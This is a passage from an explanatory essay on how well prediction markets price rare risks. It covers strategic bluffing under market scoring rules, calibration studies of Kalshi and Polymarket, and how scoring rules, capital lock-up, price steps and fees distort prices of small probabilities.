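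So Bob can't trust Alice completely. Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium for the case in which Alice can only be honest or act as though she had heads. With fair coins, she bluffs one-third of the time when she has tails. Bob knows this, so when he has heads he raises the price only to 75 cents. Alice then earns $138.63 by correcting it to zero. Bob has heads half the time, so these corrections earn her $69.31 on average. Subtracting the $40.55 that the bluff cost leaves $28.77, the same as she would have earned by being honest. If she bluffed less often, Bob would trust her more and bluffing would earn her more than honesty.

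Her last trade puts the price right. But an onlooker who acted on the 75 cents would have acted on a lie.

Whether bluffing is profitable depends on how the traders' pieces of information are related. Chen and colleagues describe customers who each buy one item from a batch, and a contract on whether the factory used good or bad materials. An item has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials were good and a 10% chance if they were bad. Once you know which materials the factory used, one customer's experience tells you nothing more about another's, a property called conditional independence. When this property holds, the only equilibrium under the logarithmic rule is for everyone to trade honestly at the first opportunity. The customers' observations overlap, so each loses value once somebody else has traded. If two inspectors each have an 80% chance of being right about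 an event with a 50% chance of happening, and b = 100, the first to trade expects to make $19.27 and the second only $12.65.

The coins are the opposite case. They are independent of each other and together determine the outcome. Chen and colleagues prove that with information like this, honest trading is not an equilibrium if anyone can trade more than once. If trading can go on indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades.

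An accident market doesn't fit either result neatly. Suppose two engineers each examine a different valve. Wear in one suggests poor maintenance, which makes wear in the other more likely, so their observations are not independent. They are still not independent once the outcome is known. A badly maintained plant will usually get through the year without an accident, so an accident-free year is only weak evidence of good maintenance. Chen and colleagues don't settle such cases.

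The favorable result for overlapping information also depends on the logarithmic score. Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, consider an event with a 2% prior probability and observers who are each right 80% of the time, with observations that are independent given the outcome. One alarming observation raises the probability from 2% to 7.5%, a second raises it to about 25% and a third to about 57%. Under the quadratic score, the third report earns the most on average, so somebody who expects to be first will wait, which is a bad property for a market in early warnings. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, finds that with normally distributed information the quadratic score never makes repeated forecasts truthful, while the logarithmic score does unless the traders' information is too closely correlated.

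Ban also gives an example in which a trader has a reason to keep quiet. An expert receives a clue about some quantity on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, and the expert receives another on Tuesday. Each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same unknown amount, so anyone who sees one of each can average them to get the exact answer. If the expert publishes his clue on Sunday, the public has a 50% chance of working out the answer on Monday. If he says nothing, he has a 75% chance of being able to announce it himself on Tuesday. Under the logarithmic score and most others, he does better by waiting.

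Traders can also have the opposite problem of rushing. When many people can get the same information, the first to trade on it takes the whole reward, so traders may spend more on speed than it is worth to anyone else. Schoenebeck and colleagues mention spectators who relay tennis scores to bettors a few seconds ahead of the broadcast, 20 of whom were once ejected from the US Open. In one of their models, traders spend the entire value of the information competing for it.

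### Whether the price ends up where it should

Bluffing may only delay information, but in some markets the information never reaches the price, even if everyone is honest. In an example adapted from Conitzer, two technicians each know the position of a different valve. Each valve is equally likely to be open or shut, and a contract pays if the two match. The technicians could work out the answer by combining what they know, but each alone thinks the chance of a match is 50% whatever he sees, so neither trades and the price stays at 50 cents. The deadlock breaks if the second valve is open even 51% of the time, because the first technician has a reason to make a small trade. The direction of that trade reveals the position of his valve, and the second technician then knows the answer.

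Ostrovsky calls a contract separable if this kind of deadlock cannot arise under any shared starting beliefs, meaning that the traders can never all agree on the contract's expected value while its true value might still be something else. He proves that in every equilibrium the price of a separable contract converges to the value the traders would reach by pooling what they know, even if there are only a few of them and they all trade strategically. For any contract that isn't separable, there are some shared starting beliefs and an equilibrium in which the price does not converge to that value.

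The proof for market scoring rules uses an imaginary onlooker who sees only the trades. Her beliefs must eventually settle as she learns from the trades. If they settled while she was still unsure of the contract's value, separability would mean that some trader could expect a worthwhile profit from correcting the forecast, however late in the trading. A trader who maximises profit would not ignore that opportunity for ever, so the onlooker's doubt must disappear. The two-coin contract is separable because it pays in only one of the four possible combinations. The market will therefore eventually reach the correct value, although Alice's bluffing can delay it.

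This strong theorem guarantees convergence only as trading approaches its end. If the accident contract runs until December, a price that becomes accurate in late December comes too late to prevent anything. The sponsor also needs to know whether the contract is separable, which depends on what each trader knows. Galanis and Mikhalishchev show that very few contracts are separable for every possible distribution of knowledge. They then let traders buy extra information. As its cost falls, most contracts, those that pay a different amount in every possible state of the world, start to work. But some can still fail at any cost above zero, including contracts that pay one amount in two states and less in two others. An ordinary yes-or-no contract fits that description if the event can happen in at least two ways and fail to happen in at least two, as a serious accident can.

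There is also some evidence that prediction markets work less well when traders' beliefs are vague. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) studied traders who cannot put an exact probability on some events and dislike betting on them. Even separable contracts can fail to combine these traders' information, and the opening price affects how much of it the market reveals. An experiment with prediction markets confirmed both findings. People probably feel this kind of uncertainty more about industrial disasters than about coin tosses.

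### Repairs and what they cost

Several designs try to remove the reasons for waiting and bluffing. In *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) identify three conditions that an ordinary market scoring rule needs for honesty under their model of belief. Traders must report in a fixed order. Each must report only once and influence the others only through that report, and each must expect that listening to the others will not reduce her own payment. Few real markets meet all three conditions. Ghoneim and Williamson design markets that need none of them and in which honesty is best even if other traders are dishonest. These markets make additional payments, which raise the sponsor's worst possible loss, and they prove that no smaller increase would be enough.

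A cheaper approach is to shrink the stakes over time. Chen and colleagues multiply the gains and losses in each later round by a factor below one, so a bluffer loses money on her false trade at nearly the full rate and wins it back at a reduced one. In the two-trader game with independent information, the price then approaches the right value exponentially fast. The drawback is that traders earn less for late information, even if they have only just discovered it. For example, an engineer who first sees a valve stick in October would miss most of the reward.

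Ban objects that this scheme reduces bluffing but doesn't prevent it, because the scheme applies the same discount to the new score and the old one. His version discounts each forecast's score according to when the trader made that forecast. With a steep enough discount, the sponsor's loss stays bounded and traders report honestly and promptly in every setting he studies except when information is perfectly correlated, like the expert's clues.

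He also considers two simpler repairs. One pays everybody the score of the final forecast, so nobody gains by making it worse. But people who know nothing can join and be paid at the sponsor's expense, and nobody has a reason to trade early. The other pays each trader only the lowest of her scores, which discourages her from trading twice. She then has to decide when to trade, and she keeps anything she learns afterwards to herself.

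To discourage wasteful races, Schoenebeck and colleagues propose a market with a deadline, in which every honest reporter expects the same reward no matter how early she reports. If the information loses value over time, they would pay each trader for how much her report adds to that value. No design solves every problem, so a sponsor who wants early warnings has to decide whether hoarding or racing is the greater danger.

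### Whether the price is the traders' average belief

Manski (2005) showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that, even if every trader is honest, a price need not be the average opinion of the market, although people often describe it that way.

His traders care only about expected profit, have limited budgets and are each too small to move the price. Suppose for simplicity that they all have the same amount to spend. Those who believe the probability is above the price p spend everything on "yes" contracts and get 1/p contracts per dollar. The rest spend everything on "no" contracts and get 1/(1 − p) per dollar. Each "yes" contract must be matched with a "no" contract, so the market balances only when the fraction of traders buying "yes" equals p. At a price of 70 cents, then, 70% of traders think the probability is above 70%, but we can't tell from the price how far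 above.

The average belief could then be as low as 49%, if those 70% of traders put the probability barely above 70% and the others put it at zero. It could be as high as 91%, if the 70% are certain of the event and the others put the probability just under 70%. In general, at a price of p, the average belief lies between p² and 2p − p², and the price is the midpoint of that range. At a price of 2 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 0.04% to almost 4%. A safety regulator would need to respond very differently to those two figures. Manski adds that his conclusions still hold if traders use the price to revise their beliefs in plausible ways.

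Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006). They describe conditions under which the price equals the average belief, and show that the two are usually close in a broad class of models. Much depends on how traders feel about risk. Manski's traders bet everything they have whenever their belief differs from the price, however slightly. More cautious traders bet more when they disagree more, so the price reflects how strongly traders disagree as well as how many are on each side. If traders value money at the logarithm of their wealth, the price is exactly the average belief weighted by wealth. If the engineer believes 2%, nine equally rich colleagues believe 0.2% and they all trade in this way, the price settles at 0.38 cents.

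That example also shows why an average may be the wrong goal, since only the engineer has looked at the valves. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper "something of a red herring", because supporters claim only that the price is a good predictor of the event. The price can be far from the average belief. If three of the observers of the 2% risk separately see something alarming, each believes 7.5%, so their average belief is also 7.5%. If they then trade honestly one after another under a market scoring rule, each starting from the price the last one left, the price ends at about 57%.

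## How accurate and how well calibrated market prices have been

It takes a very large number of settled contracts to test whether events priced at 57 cents, or at 2 cents, happen about as often as the price implies. Kalshi and Polymarket have supplied that many since 2021.

### Checking prices against what happened

The simplest check of calibration is to sort contracts into bins by price and count how many in each bin paid out. If about 300 of 1,000 contracts that traded at 30 cents paid out, the prices in that bin were well calibrated. Low-priced bins need a lot of contracts. If 10 out of 500 unrelated contracts at 2 cents pay out, the winning share matches the price, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anything from 1% to 3.6%.

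To describe all the bins with two numbers, researchers often fit a curve to the odds, a method called logistic recalibration. If p is the price and P is the frequency with which events at that price happen, the curve is

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b·ln(p/(1 − p)).

The intercept a measures any general tilt towards "yes" or "no". When a is close to zero, a slope b of 1 means good calibration. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, so favourites are underpriced and longshots overpriced. A slope below 1 means that prices are too extreme. For example, a price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. With a slope of 1.83, the true odds are 2.33^1.83, or about 4.7, which is a probability of about 83%. With a slope of 0.69, the true probability at the same price is about 64%.

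Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative, like those of the forecaster who announced a 20% chance of rain every morning. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, makes the same point about markets. In a league without draws, a market that priced every team at 50 cents to win each game would be perfectly calibrated, but one that treated every result as certain and got 1% of them wrong would be far more useful, despite being slightly miscalibrated.

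The Brier score separates those two markets. The studies in this section report it as a squared error, (r − x)², rather than as a reward, so lower is better. The score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. A forecaster who knows that an event has probability p and reports it has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) reports that in the last month of the 2024 presidential campaign, Kalshi's prices had an average Brier score of 0.182 for the seven battleground states and 0.041 for all 56 state and district contests. The second average is lower because most of the 56 contests were never in doubt. Brier scores can therefore rank two forecasters only if both answered the same questions at the same time.

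A standard formula splits the score into reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. In the rain example, where 80 days out of 400 are wet, uncertainty is 0.16. The forecaster who always announces 20% has no miscalibration and no resolution, so she scores 0.16. Her colleague, who announces 65% or 5%, also has no miscalibration but has a resolution of 0.0675, which lowers the score to 0.0925.

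Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, finds that political prices on Kalshi are by far the worst calibrated of six subjects. The average gap between price and observed frequency is 11.7 percentage points for politics and 0.8 points for sports. Politics still has a better Brier score than sports (0.119 against 0.185, where lower is better) because its prices distinguish much more sharply between events that happen and events that don't.

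### What the large studies found

In the widest study so far, published in PNAS in 2026, Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and three colleagues analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold (where people bet play money) and Metaculus (where they state probabilities instead of trading). The forecasts covered twelve subjects and were made hours to years before the outcomes. According to the abstract, quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok 2026), events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, across platforms and in many of the subjects.

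Dickerson and colleagues found errors that an average over a million forecasts can hide because they cancel out. The forecasts were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections, according to a Hebrew-language news report (בליזובסקי, 2026, *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב*). Prices in these markets are therefore likely to exaggerate the danger of war, on average.

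An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, made the stronger claim that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". Decker's objection applies to this claim, because anyone who stays close to the base rate can be calibrated years ahead. The published abstract says only that the forecasts gave informative estimates of how likely events were.

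Le looks for the conditions under which calibration fails, using 353 million trades in 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. He fits the curve separately for each subject and for each length of time left before the contract closes. These are some of his slopes for Kalshi:

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days–1 week | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
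| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

In most subjects, prices are too close to 50% a month or more before the outcome. Political prices are too close to 50% at almost any time before the outcome. A check that doesn't assume this curve shows the same pattern, with about 89% of political contracts at 75 cents paying out, compared with 69% of weather contracts at that price. Polymarket's political prices are also too close to 50%, with an average slope of 1.45, while its sports and cryptocurrency prices average 1.06. Le suggests that people with strong and opposite convictions keep political prices near the middle, but he can't test that explanation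 with his data.

The slopes are less precise than they look because thousands of trades can depend on a single election. When Le accounts for this, his standard errors grow about fiftyfold, and roughly half of the variation in slopes is estimation noise. He still finds that political prices are compressed.

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied a different Kalshi sample of 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events between 2021 and April 2025. Each contract had been open for at least a day and had drawn at least $1,000 of trading. They recorded each contract's last price of the day for up to ten days before closing. Higher-priced contracts won more often, and the average error shrank as closing approached. But cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied. On average, buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50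 cents earned a small profit.

A small error in probability is enough to produce a loss that large. A 5-cent contract that pays out 3% of the time is overpriced by only two percentage points, but its buyers lose 40% of what they spend on average. The pattern is called the favourite-longshot bias.

Bürgi and colleagues find less bias in politics than in most other subjects, whereas Le finds that politics is the worst. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies weight contracts. Bürgi and colleagues weight every contract equally on a given day, while Le's slopes give more weight to heavily traded contracts, so a few enormous election markets strongly affect the result. Anyone correcting a political price would have to know whether its market is more like those enormous ones or the smaller ones.

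Older evidence is more favourable. In 1988 the Iowa Electronic Markets predicted the candidates' shares of the presidential vote better than opinion polls did. Later studies by Joyce Berg, Thomas Rietz and colleagues reported that the markets continued to predict well and showed no favourite-longshot bias. However, these markets were tiny. Crane and Strumpf put the combined trading volume behind the main Iowa studies at less than 0.01% of the volume on Kalshi's 2024 election markets.

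### When an accurate market gives no warning

Exchanges tend to advertise their accuracy, which is a cruder measure than calibration. In March 2025 Polymarket reported that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before settlement, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50 cents. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, point out that 74% of the exchange's settled yes-or-no markets ended in "no". A forecaster who always answered "no" would have been right 74% of the time without ever warning of a risk.

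They therefore looked only at events that happened. For 208 unscheduled events in geopolitical conflicts, they found the first public report and checked the price a day earlier. The price was above 50 cents for only 56% of these events. For 51 scheduled decisions by central banks, the prices correctly indicated the decision every time.

Fan and colleagues estimate that, across 282 sets of contracts on the same event with different deadlines, only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. For example, a week before the American strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, the contract on a strike by the end of February cost 20 cents, and the contract on a strike by the end of December cost 75. Traders thought a strike likely but did not expect it so soon.

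None of this shows that the prices were miscalibrated. Events with a 20% chance sometimes happen, and a sample of events that happened will include some of them. But it does show that the advertised figure is of little use for rare dangers. If the engineer is right, a good price for her plant's accident contract is 2 cents, even on the day before an accident. On the exchange's measure, 2 cents and 0.2 cents are equally accurate every year, whether or not there is an accident.

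### Markets against poll-based models

Crane and Strumpf studied betting markets going back to 1884, but their test of accuracy covers only the American elections of 2024. They compared daily forecasts over the final month, or over as much of it as each Kalshi contract traded:

| Average Brier score | National race | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
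| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | n/a |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | n/a |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

The markets scored better than the poll-based models in the presidential race but worse than FiveThirtyEight's model in the House races. Polymarket covered only sixteen of the House districts, and scored 0.229 on them against Kalshi's 0.223.

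The national result rests on one event. The large markets gave Donald Trump a 57% to 60% chance and the models gave him 50% or 51%. He won, so the markets scored better on all 30 days. If he had lost, the models would have scored better. The seven battleground states provide less evidence than seven independent tests would, because polling errors tend to run in the same direction across states and Trump won all seven. In the Senate races, where results varied more, Kalshi's score was only 0.004 better than FiveThirtyEight's.

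In Brazil's presidential runoff in October 2026, the markets favored the losing candidate. *Reading the Count* (Coelho, 2026) reports that Kalshi and Polymarket gave the winner, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, about an 18% chance in the weeks before the vote. Coelho's own forecasts from the polls ranged from 16% to 39%, depending on how he allowed for past polling errors. A forecaster who had called both the American and the Brazilian elections a coin toss would have a Brier score of 0.25 across the two, compared with about 0.42 for Polymarket, but two elections are far too few to show that coin tosses are better.

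The count gives a cleaner test, because the votes were fixed and the results were public as they came in. By 19:15, with 1.6% of polling sections counted, a Brazilian website's live projection gave Lula a 99.8% chance. The two exchanges did not reach 90% until 20:24, with 46% counted. They were quicker on the night of the first round, when the early totals already resembled the final result, and reached 90% an hour before Coelho's own projection did. Traders seem to have handled the count well when it was easy to interpret, but slowly when they had to compare each town's results with its earlier vote.

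### Markets against other forecasters

Prediction markets have produced some of their best results on weather. Kalshi lists daily contracts on the next day's highest temperature in several American cities. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, converted five years of these prices into hourly forecasts. The market beat the National Blend of Models, the most accurate single public forecast, in six of seven cities. Across all seven, the market's typical error was already about 10% smaller after the first hour of trading. From one update to the next, the official forecast moved four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards the forecast.

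That is compatible with Le's finding that weather prices are too extreme in the final hours. Crosier tests the market's central estimate of the temperature, while Le tests how confident traders were about particular contracts, and traders can have the best central estimate and still be too sure of it.

Crane and Strumpf cite a 2026 study by Diercks, Katz and Wright in which Kalshi's prices predicted inflation and unemployment figures at least as accurately as Bloomberg's survey of economists. But Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, found that markets predicted infectious disease less accurately than simple statistical forecasts did. They note that the traders are self-selected and typically know little epidemiology. This result is worrying for the use of such markets to forecast public hazards, since an epidemic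 is much more like an industrial accident than a football match is.

A panel of skilled forecasters has predicted interest rate decisions better than Polymarket. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared their forecasts of whether four central banks would raise, cut or hold rates at 25 meetings. The panel had the better score on 76% of days. Its Brier score, averaged by meeting, was 0.102, compared with 0.126 for Polymarket (lower is better). Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells the panel's forecasts, and he published the comparison to rebut a rival's claim. The panel and Polymarket did forecast the same outcomes, and he says he included every day for which both had a forecast. But because the 1,756 daily comparisons cover only 25 meetings, the effective sample size is closer to 25 than to 1,756.

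Research tournaments offer fairer tests because the organisers can randomly choose who trades. For geopolitical questions, researchers assigned some people to markets and others to prediction polls, in which each person states a probability, updates it at will and receives a score. An algorithm then combines the probabilities. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that the best polls, combined by the best algorithms, were often at least as accurate as the markets.

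The accuracy of a combined forecast depends heavily on the algorithm that combines the opinions. A plain average understates the combined evidence when people hold different pieces of it, as with the three observers who each gave a probability of 7.5% when their pooled evidence pointed to 57%. Good algorithms push the average away from 50% and give more weight to people with better records.

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, compared the two methods using the same people by asking traders to state a probability each time they traded. When combined by an algorithm, these stated probabilities were at least as accurate as the market prices, and combining them with prices was more accurate than using prices alone. The traders therefore knew things that the prices did not reflect. Because they had no particular reason to lie, the result shows that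 honest opinions can be combined without a market, but leaves open whether a market can get honest opinions from people with something to hide.

*Predicting replicability* makes a similar comparison by pooling four projects in which researchers used markets and surveys to predict whether published findings would hold up when the studies were repeated. The markets were right about 75 of the 103 findings and the surveys about 68, a difference that could easily be luck. With both methods, the researchers overestimated the share of findings that would hold up by about ten percentage points.

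By 2026 AI forecasters were also beating the markets. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a startup founder whose system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder's system beat Kalshi and Polymarket by around 25%. Profits like these mean some prices were wrong by more than the cost of trading on them. They don't measure accuracy across a common set of questions, because traders bet only where they disagree with the price.

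Comparing AI forecasts with market prices also tends to become less informative as AI systems trade. When a system buys a contract priced below its forecast, it pushes the price towards that forecast, and if enough systems trade, beating the market means beating the other systems. Most of the evidence in this section predates AI trading on any significant scale, so it may understate how accurate prices will be from now on.

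### Play money and thin markets

Markets without real money have mostly done well, although they should do badly if payment is what makes traders honest. In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) examined 1,141 markets that his own company, Hypermind, ran between 2014 and 2026. When the prices were sorted into bins five points wide, they differed from the observed frequencies by less than one point on average. In a newspaper column, *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls an experiment from more than twenty years ago that he believes settled the matter. It found that a play-money exchange and a real-money one were about equally accurate on the same American football games. Servan-Schreiber has a business to promote, but Dickerson and colleagues also found good calibration across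 platforms that included play-money Manifold.

Traders who can win only points still produce good prices, presumably because they enjoy being right or want to climb the rankings. This is awkward for the central argument, because it means the accuracy of real-money markets can't be attributed to the money. Pride is also enough only when traders have no reason to hide what they think. A football fan risks nothing by trading on his real opinion of Sunday's game, but the engineer may be risking her job. None of these accuracy studies tests whether points or dollars would outweigh that risk.

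Neither higher volume nor larger trades have consistently reduced bias in prices. Bürgi and colleagues divided their contracts into five groups by volume and found the favourite-longshot bias in all of them. It was worst in the group with the least trading, but did not shrink steadily with volume across the other four. Contracts with larger average trades did no better. On Kalshi's political markets, Le finds that prices were more compressed in trades of more than 100 contracts (a slope of 1.74) than in trades of a single contract (1.19). The gap on Polymarket is smaller and could be due to chance.

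*Price as Focal Point* (2026) reproduces figures for the 2024 elections in which 78% of Kalshi's markets and 67% of Polymarket's predicted better than chance. PredictIt, a small exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, did better than both. Crane and Strumpf found that PredictIt was much less accurate than both in the national race, with a Brier score of 0.219. The two rankings use different measures and different sets of contracts, so they can't show whether betting limits make prices more or less accurate.

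Very thin markets do seem to perform worse. FiveThirtyEight beat Kalshi overall across 24 House districts, and Kalshi had the better score in only four. Those 24 markets drew a total of $236,000 over six days, or about $10,000 each. Crane and Strumpf say the sample is too small to show whether Kalshi did worse because the markets were thin or because it had a bad week. A market on accidents at one chemical plant would probably be thinner still, and studies of pricing provide little evidence about such markets, partly because researchers exclude them. Bürgi and colleagues dropped every contract with less than $1,000 of trading, as well as those with a gap of more than 20 cents between the best offers to buy and sell.

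### What the samples leave out

Researchers can study only the questions that exchanges list. In Bürgi and colleagues' sample, markets most often lasted 24 hours. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* describes risk monitoring as the one area where the questions bettors trade on match what readers want to know. Its examples include a Pakistani strike on India by Friday, 10,000 measles cases in a year, and an American bank failure by the end of January. News organisations would report any of these events at once, and the public already argues about how likely they are. Good calibration on such questions is therefore weak evidence that markets would be well calibrated about a hazard that only a few employees have seen.

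The samples are also smaller when counted by event instead of by contract. The strike on Iran settled 18 Polymarket contracts at once, all of them "yes". An election settles hundreds, and a surprise in one state usually comes with surprises in others. A million forecasts therefore provide far fewer than a million independent tests, and such tests are scarcest for the rare, large events that move many contracts together.

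Le also could use only contracts that ended in a definite "yes" or "no". These made up 98.6% of the Kalshi contracts past their closing date, but 94.1% of those in politics. The excluded contracts may well be the disputed ones, where traders had the most reason to worry about being paid.

For tail risks, the most serious gap in the evidence is at extreme prices. Le excludes every trade below 5 cents or above 95 because a one-cent change at those prices has an outsized effect on the fitted curve. In the data of Bürgi and colleagues, about two-thirds of all recorded prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90. They include these prices, but Kalshi traded only in whole cents during the period they studied, so the lowest possible price was 1 cent, too high to express the official 0.2% for the plant.

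Extending Le's curves to lower prices is also unsafe, because the result depends on which slope is used. With no intercept and the slope for political contracts more than a month from closing, a price of 2 cents would correspond to a probability of 0.12%, which is lower than the official figure. With the slope for weather contracts in their last hour, the same price would correspond to 6.4%.

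## Why small probabilities are the hardest to price

An error of one or two cents hardly matters when a contract costs 50 cents, but at 2 cents it can double the apparent risk or reduce it to zero. Payments and prices are both too coarse for such small probabilities. The first example is the amount the engineer loses if she reports the official figure instead of her own.

### What it costs to report 0.2%

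Suppose the plant's insurer pays the engineer $1,000 times her score. She believes 2%, and these are her payments under each rule:

| Rule and report | Quiet year | Accident | Average, if the risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, 2% | $999.60 | $39.60 | $980.40 |
| Brier, 0.2% | $1,000.00 | $4.00 | $980.08 |
| Logarithmic, 2% | −$20.20 | −$3,912 | −$98.04 |
| Logarithmic, 0.2% | −$2.00 | −$6,215 | −$126.25 |

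Under the Brier score, the false report lowers her expected score by (0.02 − 0.002)², or 0.000324, which is worth 32 cents. Under the logarithmic score, it lowers her expected score by about 0.028, which is worth $28.

The Brier score penalizes a misreport according to how many percentage points it is from what the forecaster believes. Reporting 0.2% instead of 2% therefore carries the same expected penalty as reporting 48.2% instead of 50%, since both are off by 1.8 points, although the first makes a danger look ten times smaller and the second would hardly change anybody's mind. The logarithmic score depends on ratios. After an accident, someone who said 0.2% scores ln 10, or about 2.3, below someone who said 2%. Under this rule, the expected penalty for reporting 0.2% instead of 2% is over 40 times the penalty for reporting 48.2% instead of 50%.

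In return, the logarithmic rule imposes very large penalties after a disaster. Even the honest engineer owes $3,912 if an accident happens. The insurer could pay her a $98 fee upfront so that she breaks even on average, but she would still need to find the money in the one year out of 50 when an accident happens.

An expected loss of $28 won't deter someone with a career to protect. To raise it to $1,000, the insurer would have to multiply the logarithmic score by about $35,400, or the Brier score by $3.1 million. Under the logarithmic score, the engineer would then owe $139,000 after an accident if she had told the truth and $220,000 if she had said 0.2%. If she had said zero, she would owe an infinite amount, so the insurer has to forbid reports below some minimum, and anyone who believes the risk is lower than that can't report truthfully.

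Larger stakes also make risk aversion matter more, so an engineer who fears a $139,000 bill has a reason to report more than 2%. Karimi and Dimitrov find a similar conflict in market scoring rules. Within a family such as the logarithmic one, a larger subsidy means that a trader's report can differ more from her belief. A smaller subsidy narrows this gap, but each trade then moves the price more.

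### Money tied up for a year

Even if nobody has a reason to lie, it may not pay anyone to correct the price of an unlikely event. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year and the contract costs 3 cents. A trader who wants to bring the price down buys "no" contracts at 97 cents. Each pays 99 cents on average, so she expects to earn about 2.1% over the year. In November 2026, the *Interest Rates* page of Interactive Brokers, a large American broker, listed about 2.96% on idle cash in larger accounts, so she would do better to leave her money in cash at that rate.

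If safe interest is 3% and the exchange pays none, the price of this 1% risk has to exceed 3.9 cents before selling the contract earns more on average than a bank deposit. A contract on something impossible could cost 2.9 cents all year without anyone wanting to sell it. Underpricing is easier to correct, because a buyer ties up only a few cents per contract. Someone who believes the risk is 2% will buy at any price below about 1.94 cents.

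Now suppose the plant's contract costs 2.5 cents. Traders who believe the official 0.2% would earn 2.4% a year by selling, which isn't enough to make them sell. The engineer won't buy either, because she thinks the contract is worth only 2 cents. The price is therefore the same whether or not anybody has looked at the valves.

Exchanges can remove most of this problem by paying interest. As of December 2026, Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions, including collateral. Polymarket pays 4.00% on positions in certain markets, which it says is meant to keep long-term prices accurate. At Kalshi's rate, the seller of the 1% risk expects to earn about 5.6% in total, compared with 3.5% for leaving the cash in her account. But Kalshi pays only American users with an average balance of at least $250, and Polymarket chooses which markets qualify. Either exchange can change its rate at any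 time, so a trader can't count on the current rate for a contract that runs for years.

The evidence on how much lock-up matters in practice is mixed. Le found that longshots on Kalshi tend to be more overpriced when the market is further from closing, as we would expect if lock-up matters. But Le left out trades below 5 cents, and other explanations would also fit the pattern.

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) tests the idea more directly on Polymarket. In an election with three candidates, a trader normally needs $3 in collateral to create and sell a "yes" contract on each. Some events let her back all three contracts with the same dollar, since only one candidate can win. If a shortage of cash kept longshots overpriced, their buyers should lose less in those events. Instead, they lost 7.8%, compared with 5.9% in other events, when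 every contract counts equally. This counts against a simple explanation based on cash, but it doesn't show that sharing collateral makes overpricing worse, because the comparison is between different events.

### Price steps and fees

When Kalshi traded only in whole cents, a trader who believed the official 0.2% could sell at 1 cent or not at all. According to Kalshi's technical documentation, updated in November 2026, each market now has its own grid of permitted prices. Some markets allow steps of a tenth of a cent near zero and near a dollar, and combos allow steps of a hundredth of a cent below 1 cent. The engineer could bid 0.7 cents only if the exchange gave her contract one of these finer grids.

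Fees are also high relative to the price of cheap contracts. Under the formula Kalshi filed with its regulator in 2022, the fee is 7% of P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars, and the total is rounded up to the next cent. Someone who buys 100 contracts at 1 cent each pays a 7-cent fee on a $1 purchase, while someone who buys only one pays a 1-cent fee, which doubles the cost.

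Flat fees can stop trading in rare events altogether. In September 2026, InGame, a gambling news site, listed a fee of 2 cents per contract at Robinhood. That fee would cancel the 2 cents that a trader expects to gain by selling a 1% risk at 3 cents. It would also deter the engineer, who would pay 2.2 cents in all for a contract she values at 2 cents. In some markets, Kalshi used to charge traders a flat quarter of a cent when someone accepted their standing offers. InGame notes that this charge took a quarter of the stake on an event with a 1% chance. Kalshi has since replaced it with a fee that shrinks as the probability approaches zero or 100%.

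Fees don't push prices in one particular direction, but they let errors in both directions survive. The whole-cent minimum can only push prices up.

### Why people overpay for longshots

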